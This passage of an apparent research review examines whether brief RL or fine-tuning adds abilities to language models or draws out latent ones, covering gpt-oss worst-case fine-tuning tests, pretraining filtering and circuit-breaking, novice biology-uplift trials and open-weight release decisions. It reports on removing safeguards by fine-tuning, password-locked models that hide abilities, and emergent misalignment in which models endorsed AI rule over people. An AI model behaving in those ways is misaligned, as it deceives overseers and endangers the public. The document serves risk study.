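| Put it in the prompt with a solution, without training | 59.0% |
| Trained on it, with a reward for any final answer in a readable format | 65.4% |
| Trained on it, with a reward for the correct answer | 72.8% |

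Rewarding format alone produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained. About 40% of the untrained model's answers to MATH500 ended in repetition, which sometimes prevented it from giving a final answer. Its score of 36.0% was therefore a poor measure of the mathematics it could do. The remaining 7.4 points probably reflect better reasoning, or at least more reliable use of the reasoning it already had.

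Results for other models support this. Qwen's developer had also released a version of the same model fine-tuned to follow instructions. That version scored 73.4% before this training and 74.6% after training on the wind problem. Training on one problem had brought the original model to about the level its developer had already reached with ordinary fine-tuning. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training it on all 1,209 problems produced no higher score.

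"One example" also understates how much the model practiced. It made about a thousand attempts at the problem in each round of training, and the best results came after more than a thousand rounds, or over a million attempts. But every reward depended on the same known answer, so the repetition added no further outside information. Whatever mathematics the model used on the other 500 problems must therefore have come from pretraining or from its own attempts.

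### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than this. They usually compare models before and after training by their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is about 92%. If training raises pass@1 to 30%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%. Researchers call this sharpening, because training has made the model more reliable at something it could already do. If training adds a new ability, pass@k should rise clearly even when k is large.

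*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands capability only if it adds a problem to that set. This definition is clear but hard to apply. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write nearly any correct solution by luck. In practice, researchers stop at a few hundred attempts, where a problem the model would solve once in a million tries looks the same as one it could never solve.

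Several recent experiments found that training only sharpened abilities the model already had. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model was more consistent and tried fewer different approaches. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues took 29 arithmetic word problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. About 24% of its attempts succeeded, so these problems were not very hard for it, and the result is little evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

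Du and colleagues also examined a small model's internal activity and found that training had mostly changed features related to layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When they strengthened these features in the original model, its score under strict marking rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% it reached through training. Scores changed much less under lenient marking, which ignored the format, so the short training had mostly fixed the format. Another 2,000 steps of training raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the mathematics.

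There is also a theoretical argument for sharpening. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) bases it on the fact that rewards reinforce only answers a model sometimes produces. But practice on other problems could make an unsolved one solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training stalls on the problems that most need new reasoning, but argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

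The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from experiments in which researchers controlled all of a model's training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a small model on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They measured pass@128 and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

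On problems of 2 to 10 operations, the model became more reliable but its pass@128 did not improve. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points when the model was trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond its pretraining. The model could solve some of these training problems at first, so it received some rewards. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not reliably have this effect. These results may explain part of the disagreement, because studies that found only sharpening often tested mathematics that pretraining had covered heavily. They are also evidence against producing an expert by training only on easy exercises, since the useful problems were at the limit of what the model could do.

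*KARL* (2026) reports gains beyond sharpening in a model trained to find and use information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the model did better in two attempts than the original had in sixteen. This is a large improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could not have found the solutions.

Another approach is to identify which of the model's choices the training changed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from a competition for strong school students, before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised its score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice of the next word, or part of a word, wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of the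 text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the untrained model start the same way recovered 35% of the gain from training. Making the untrained model favour its more probable answers more strongly did not help on these problems, although it helped a little on easier ones. The untrained model could evidently carry out most of the steps in a good solution but made poor choices at a few important points. Whether better choices at those points count as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. They changed little of the text but let the model solve some problems much more often.

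Supervised fine-tuning and distillation may add more than reinforcement learning, because the model sees solutions it did not write. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the case for sharpening includes evidence that distillation from a stronger teacher does increase pass@k. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) studied attention heads, which pass information between words in a language model. On mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning and distillation brought many additional heads into use, and most remained active. Reinforcement learning brought in fewer and continually dropped those that did not lead to rewards.

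An attention head that becomes active on a task does not necessarily reflect a new ability, because the head existed in the untrained model and may have served a similar function on other tasks. When Park and colleagues switched off some of the additional heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, its score on one competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. Doing the same in a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so neither change is very reliable.

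Together, the experiments suggest that brief reinforcement learning mostly fixes a model's answer format and makes it more reliable. Longer training can also teach a model to combine skills in ways it could not before, if it sometimes succeeds at first. None of these experiments shows a model acquiring a body of specialist knowledge from rewards alone.

### Changing conduct without adding skill

A little training can also change how a model behaves across many subjects without making it better at any of them. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained only to write insecure code then endorsed extremist politics and AI rule over people.

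To find out how misaligned behaviour spreads, researchers gave each model harmful examples from one of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and one of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They then tested each model on all twelve combinations, counting an answer as misaligned only if it was harmful and coherent.

The harmful behaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write harmful summaries of medical texts. Fine-tuning on good examples from almost any combination of task and subject then brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero, whichever combination had caused them.

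Askin and colleagues did not measure whether the models had become more skilled. But a model that can give good advice about money already knows enough to give bad advice. The behaviour was also easy to reverse, which would be unlikely if it depended on a large amount of new knowledge. The models seem to have switched between ways of responding that they already had. The password-locked models did something similar when training in one subject made them answer well in others.

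Improvement across many subjects is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that a model has learned new skills. If a model trained on a few harmless exercises gives fuller answers to questions in chemistry, biology and computing, it has probably become more willing to answer or changed its style. Either change can still make the model more dangerous, but it must already have had the dangerous knowledge.

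### From identical elements to pretraining

On Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, it is puzzling that one problem about wind on a sail could improve a model's answers to hundreds of problems in other branches of mathematics. The puzzle disappears if the shared elements came from pretraining and the exercise only led the model to use them. The argument has three premises:

1. Pretraining gives a model many of the elements that expert tasks require.
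2. A few examples can be enough to make the model use elements it already has.
3. A few examples cannot supply a large number of elements that it lacks.

A small amount of training can therefore greatly improve performance on an expert task only if the model already has most of what the task requires.

The first premise is hard to check for commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what was in the pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could check it because they wrote the text themselves. In a second experiment, they pretrained models on problems set mostly in one kind of story, with varying amounts of very simple problems set in another. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning, half of it on the second kind of story. When the simple problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the models failed to carry their skill over to the second kind of story. At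 1% they succeeded, even on problems that took 20 operations.

This shows that a little early exposure can make later training effective. But the later training used 200,000 samples, so the result is not evidence about very small amounts of training. The models also had only 100 million parameters.

Larger models depend on earlier training in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning greatly improved a Qwen model's reasoning but failed on a Llama model. The book attributes this to Qwen's earlier training on text rich in reasoning, which had taught it to notice and correct its own mistakes. Qwen and Llama also differ in other ways, so a better test is to give a model the missing training and then repeat the reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that researchers did this in 2025 with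 a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. The model began to improve again after further pretraining on text that contained particular reasoning habits.

The password-locked models are the best evidence for the second premise, since they certainly had the ability and often needed only one demonstration to recover it. Recovering an ability also requires changing few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, closed 95% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. But the premise is only that a few examples *can* be enough. Fine-tuning sometimes failed on the password-locked models too, and an ability that a model rarely uses may need better examples or a different method.

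To test the third premise, researchers need to measure how much a model has learned. Donoway and colleagues propose a quantity called excess description length:

excess description length = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first training example just before it trains on that example, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum measures how many bits of generally useful information the model has absorbed from the correct answers.

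Suppose two models start by guessing on questions with four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question. Both finish with a loss of 0.5 bits. The first model reaches that final loss after one example, so only that example adds to the sum, and the total is 1.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples. Its loss over those examples averages 1.25 bits, 0.75 above the final level, so its total is 750 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first very probably had the ability already, while the second may have had to learn it.

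*Bits That Count* reports that when real models already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits in a single example were often enough to recover a large share of their best performance. Controlled experiments confirmed that this effect depended on prior knowledge.

The same accounting shows that a small training set can teach only a limited amount. If a model is guessing, the answers to 160 questions with four options contain at most 320 bits, about as much as forty typed characters, which is too little to hold a specialist education. This limit applies only to the answers, and a model that trains on the full text of a textbook or on long worked solutions can absorb far more. The third premise is therefore safe for a short list of exercises but weaker for a large body of teaching material, which may contain some of the missing elements.

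The premise also has to be about the elements of a skill rather than the complete skill. The model that learned to solve longer arithmetic problems already knew every operation and learned to chain more of them together. If an expert task is mostly a new arrangement of steps a model can already perform, practice with rewards might improve the model more than the exercises would suggest.

The argument can become circular, as the theory of identical elements can, if researchers call an ability latent whenever a little training works and absent whenever it fails. They can avoid this by establishing what the model knows before they train it, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with passwords and Zhang, Neubig and Yue did by controlling pretraining. A tester with an ordinary model usually cannot do either. For that tester, rapid improvement after a few examples is good evidence of a latent ability,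 but slow improvement is only weak evidence that the ability is absent, because the examples or the method may have been poor.

### How far the comparison with people holds

A single demonstration seems to lead a locked model to use an ability it already has. The closest human parallel is the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, which led students to apply a story they already remembered.

A pretrained model given a few examples is more like a qualified chemist who has not taken an exam for years than a pupil in a classroom. The model may have already processed many university chemistry textbooks. A twelve-year-old has not read them, so a page of chemistry exercises has no expert knowledge to bring out. The chemist does badly at first because the question format is unfamiliar, and one practice paper might raise the chemist's score a lot, but it would not teach a schoolchild what the chemist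 knows.

For the same reason, the disappointing results of memory games and chess lessons do not show that a small amount of training must have a small effect on a model. But they are consistent with the third premise, since general practice did not give the learners what they lacked.

Training also spreads differently in models than in people. A few examples of good answers in one subject can change how a model answers in all the others, as if studying geometry made a student try harder in history too. This sometimes happens with people, when they gain confidence or stop pretending to be bad at something, but not reliably.

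Pretraining may not give a model all of an expert's tacit knowledge. If some of that knowledge is missing from the pretraining text and the model cannot infer it from what is there, training on a few examples of other tasks will not bring it out.

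## Fine-tuning tests in hazardous subjects

If a little training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the danger from an open-weight model depends largely on how much hazardous expertise it learned in pretraining. Nobody can determine this by inspecting the weights, but developers can train the model further and compare its test scores with an expert baseline, the score of qualified specialists on the same test. Most of the tests are proxy tests, which measure skills that hazardous work would require without using hazardous material.

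### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills, specialist training data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. In biology they relied on four main tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
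|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80%, from the answers most experts chose | Close | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Written answers about biological risks | About 20% | Above | Within the margin of error |
| Finding mistakes in published procedures | 54%, which about one expert in five would beat | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | A level that about one in five of 12 experts would beat | Below | Clearly above |

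"Expert" means something different from row to row. The answer most experts choose is usually better than a typical expert's own answer, so 80% is a demanding standard. The baselines in the last two rows are also above the average expert. A model can therefore fall below the baseline on these tests and still do better than some specialists.

The models remained weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures even after training aimed at this skill. This is more serious than missing factual knowledge, because a person can look up a fact but may not realise that a step has gone wrong.

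Wallace and colleagues also compared the trained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high biological risk. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, even when R1 could search the web.

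These comparisons with other open-weight models are uneven, because Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss. They acknowledge that this led them to underestimate what a determined person could get out of the other models. Some of gpt-oss's lead may come from the extra training. The fairest comparison is probably with the version of gpt-oss without extra training or web search. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as that version or better, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

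The computer security experiment is closer to a test of easy-to-hard generalization. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking competition puzzles that were at school or college level or had no rating, then tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps, no version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints, and neither did o3. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four percentage points.

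Part of the explanation is that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively to work through long tasks. Most of its failures had little to do with computer security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Practice on easier puzzles made little difference here, though it might be expected to correct general habits like these.

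OpenAI trained gpt-oss with specialist data, a large budget and its own methods, and the model still scored below the expert baseline at finding mistakes. A novice with a school textbook would have none of these advantages, and would probably lack the expertise needed to assemble some of the biology data. The results therefore set a rough upper limit on what simple training could do for gpt-oss, and easy exercises would be very unlikely to raise it above the expert baseline.

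The limit is only as reliable as the training behind it. Wallace and colleagues say that their specialist data covered only some of the relevant skills, that they used fairly basic tools, and that further pretraining on biology might have added knowledge their method could not. The limit also applies only to one model from 2025. A newer model with more latent ability could outperform the experts without further training. SecureBio has since reported that a model it tested before release outscored every expert on its virology troubleshooting test. Ellison, Lee and colleagues found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026) that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that seem most relevant to real risks.

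A model also gains more when the training material is closer to the hazardous subject. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that, in chemistry, training on harmless material from a nearby specialty closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and a stronger one. Material from more distant science closed much less.

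### Models that never read the hazardous text

The same training should achieve much less in a model whose pretraining left out the hazardous subject. OpenAI partly did this with gpt-oss by filtering out harmful material and cutting several collections of biology text by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved those collections. Halving the text may have had little effect because a model can learn the same fact from many documents.

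In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to remove nearly all material related to biological threats from pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text that had passed through automatic filters. The filters also removed a good deal of harmless science, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

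To measure the models' knowledge of the removed subject, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also used a second version that compares the probability the model assigns to each option without showing it the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

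They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text directly about the missing subject. The models' scores stayed low through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of two thousand books. Other researchers had undone safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. The models may have learned so little because the new text was only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens they had read in pretraining.

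In another experiment, which is more relevant to simple training, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on ordinary text with no special connection to biology. They compared the filtered models with models that had been trained on unfiltered data and then given circuit-breaking to suppress the unwanted knowledge. The circuit-broken models soon began to do better on questions about the hazardous subject, but the filtered models did not.

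Unrelated text could hardly have taught either kind of model much about biological threats. The circuit-broken models must have kept most of their knowledge, and the training only made it usable again, while the filtered models had no comparable knowledge to recover. This is some of the best evidence that the effect of simple training depends on prior knowledge, because the researchers controlled the pretraining data and gave the models the same later training.

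Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. They point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. Circuit-breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so the two safeguards complement each other. But every safeguard and combination they tested failed when they fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.

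A failed experiment shows how unreliable the scores can be. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on documents containing deliberately false information about the subject, hoping to lower their scores further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The false documents should not have taught the models correct facts, so the researchers suspect the models became familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. In any multiple-choice test, a small rise after training on simple examples could have the same cause.

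The models were also small, and the unfiltered one answered only about half of the original test correctly. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general science, or learn them faster when someone supplies the text. The test covers facts, so the results are weak evidence of whether a filtered model could plan or troubleshoot laboratory work.

### Novices answering questions at a computer

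A model's above-expert score would matter less if people could not use its answers to get results. Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether novices could do so with leading models from mid-2025. Nobody had fine-tuned these models for the purpose, so the studies are evidence about how far a model's ability carries over to its user.

The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested people on difficult biology questions and programming tasks done at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the questions for two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, each typically did one longer task under one randomly assigned condition.

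Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. This is a large effect, though most answers were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy is odds of 5 to 95 and 17% is odds of 17 to 83.

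Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On virology troubleshooting, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. On basic methods in molecular biology, experts scored higher, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models. Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no help from colleagues, so the comparison probably makes the novices look closer to experts than they would be at work.

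The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice the novices' average. Some novices may have rejected good answers or failed to ask for what they needed. Novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they scored only about 45% on average with models and about 35% without.

### Written plans

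People can also get expert-quality advice from a model and still produce a plan not much better than one they could have made using the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. Participants wrote plans in one hazardous field: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some used the model to revise a plan they had already written. Nobody carried out the plans; specialists marked them without knowing which had involved the model.

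The researchers counted the model's help as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revisions. By this standard, the model gave material help only in the radiological field. Specialists still judged the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans and 69% of the chemistry plans to be at expert level or better. After the developers added safeguards, a repeat test found no material help in any field.

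The biological result does not necessarily conflict with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found, because a plan can fail through one weak part even if the person writing it can answer fixed-answer questions correctly. But the plans' scores are only expert opinions about what would happen, which the researchers could not check against real outcomes.

### Novices in the laboratory

The second February study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), put people in a laboratory. The researchers had seen models outscore specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access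 to leading models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented the steps of a hazardous procedure, and they could try each one as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain either.

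| Outcome | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people with good attendance | 62.5% | 79.7% |

So few people finished the three tasks that the first row is almost uninformative. The ratio between the groups is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would succeed. With the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

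After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also tended to get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some movements are easier to learn by watching.

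Forecasters had expected a larger effect. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes predictions by specialists and by superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting events. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters predicted 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the central tasks. The forecasters thought the risk would rise less than laboratory skill, associating a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

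One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which text does not convey well. Another is that the models were often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), after reading the participants' conversations with the models.

One task required people to choose the right materials and method at a computer before they began work by hand. Sixty people with models ordered materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having ordered the right ones. But many had also ordered wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 used wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). On the original count, the rate would have been 12 of 56 (21%).

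If 41% of all 60 had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, but better advice at the computer might still have helped a good deal. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

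### Why a good score can go with a failed task

Even without wrong advice, small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that is 95% reliable on each step has about a 36% chance of finishing 20 independent steps without a mistake, while one that is 99% reliable has about an 82% chance. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by only four percentage points.

People who notice a mistake can often correct it. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p at the first attempt, and they notice a share c of their mistakes and repeat each of those steps once. The chance of getting a step right is then:

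p + (1 − p) × c × p

The first term is the chance of succeeding at the first attempt. The second is the chance that the person makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it. With p at 95% and c at 80%, the chance of success is 98.8% per step, or about 79% over 20 steps. The table gives the chance of completing all 20 steps for other values of p and c.

| Reliability of each step | No mistakes noticed | 20% noticed | 80% noticed |
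|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 18% | 57% |
| 95% | 36% | 44% | 79% |
| 99% | 82% | 85% | 96% |

Someone who is 95% reliable gains almost as much from learning to notice most mistakes as from becoming 99% reliable. If gpt-oss is weak at finding mistakes in practice, as it is on the tests, it would be much further behind an expert on a long procedure than on a single question. But a modest improvement at finding mistakes could make a large difference to the whole task.

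Models may already help novices in this way. In the computer-based study, the share of responses in which people corrected a major error was 37 percentage points higher when they had access to models. The interval is wide, from 6 to 67 points, and a language model judged what counted as a correction. Zhang and colleagues think correcting errors may have contributed more to the improvement than the explanations people said they found most useful.

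The formula assumes that a repeated step has the same chance of success as the first attempt. That is reasonable for a slip of the hand but not for a misunderstanding. Someone who has chosen the wrong material will keep failing unless they find out why. This may be one reason unlimited attempts did not help the laboratory novices more. If each run through a 20-step task had an independent 36% chance of success, five runs would have about an 89% chance of at least one success, but most participants failed despite weeks of trying.

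Wallace and colleagues allowed for related failures when they estimated how often gpt-oss would have to try the professional hacking puzzles. They used the pass@k formula, in which p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, but replaced k with a smaller number:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is below 1, additional attempts count for less because they tend to fail in the same way. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, those hundred attempts count as only ten, and the chance is about 10%. Wallace and colleagues used this method to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching published code for weaknesses, but an intruder who made hundreds of attempts on a live system would risk being noticed.

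An average score can also hide a single step that nearly always fails. Suppose a model gets 19 steps right 99% of the time and the remaining one right 10% of the time. Its average reliability is nearly 95%, but its chance of completing all 20 steps is only about 8%. If a human helper already knows how to do the weak step, the chance rises to about 83%. The model could therefore be nearly useless to a novice but very useful to someone who has the one skill it lacks.

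Specialists' low scores on some of the tests are misleading. Experts averaged about 22% on virology troubleshooting, yet virologists do complete experiments. At work they can usually consult colleagues, repeat a measurement or wait a day for a result, while the test limits their time and gives them no results to learn from. A model that outscores them has answered more questions correctly, but it has not had to recover from its own mistakes.

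### Choosing the next experiment

Recent models still seem to struggle with that part of scientific work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics research. Each model received the records the laboratory had at the time and had to decide what to do next. Biologists checked the tasks, each of which had 20 to 22 marking criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision.

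The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria. With only 20 tasks, the 95% intervals run from about 33% to 49%. The researchers had also reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which partly explains the low scores. A laboratory's own decision is also not always the best or the only good one.

Reilly and colleagues found that the models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. In this, the models resembled the students who remembered the fortress story but did not think to apply it to the tumour problem.

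## What release decisions should take into account

A company that runs its model as a hosted service can usually correct a bad release decision. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close users' accounts. If a later test reveals a new danger, the company can tighten those checks or withdraw the model. If a company has released the model's weights, neither step affects copies people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after the developer has lost control, but only at the right chokepoints.

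A model can also become more capable after release, because people who download it can apply training methods and data that did not exist when the developer tested it. The French AI company Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own service on October 6, 2026, and published the weights later that month. In between, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%.

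The 13-point gain is not an estimate of how much a misuser could add, because few people outside Mistral could train the model as well as the company can, and the test does not measure hazardous skill. But the model was already among the best of its kind and still improved a good deal within a month. A safety test on the preview would have evaluated a weaker model than the one the public received.

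### Testing for an upper limit

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, by prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Researchers often use it to find out what a model knows, but a developer deciding on a release needs to estimate an upper limit on how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a human adversary who modifies it or interacts with it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls elicitation for this purpose human-bounding elicitation.

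The developer first chooses a measure of harm, then builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful task or contains easier parts of it. Testers try to get the model to perform as well as possible on the proxy task. The developer then uses the result to estimate how much harm the model could do in real use.

The testers, often called a red team, stand in for attackers, so the limit holds only if they are at least as capable as those attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled than any of them. If the red team cannot get dangerous performance out of the model, a lone attacker is unlikely to do so with the same methods.

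The limit fails if the adversary has better data, more computing power or a method the red team did not try. It also fails if the proxy task leaves out a skill that matters, or if methods improve after the test. Redwood Research doubts that any red team could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which keeps finding new ways to improve published models.

The community that fine-tunes open-weight models affects the risk of a release even if nearly everyone in it means well. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, such as general science, can also give it hazardous abilities. A university group might publish a version that is much better at planning experiments, and an attacker could download it without doing any training. The developer therefore has to consider what the most skilled legitimate users might make, as well as what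 an attacker could make alone.

Redwood Research suggests that developers can either forecast how much methods will improve or repeat the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests works well for a hosted model, since the developer can act on a bad result. With open weights, a later test can warn the public and help people prepare, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The original release decision therefore has to include the forecast.

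### The two questions about gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to establish this kind of limit with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used the results. OpenAI first confirmed that the ordinary version was below its "High" threshold in each area of severe risk that it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could.

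OpenAI then asked whether an adversary could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in computer security. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought the model to that level. The company also judged that publishing gpt-oss was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology, given how well existing ones scored.

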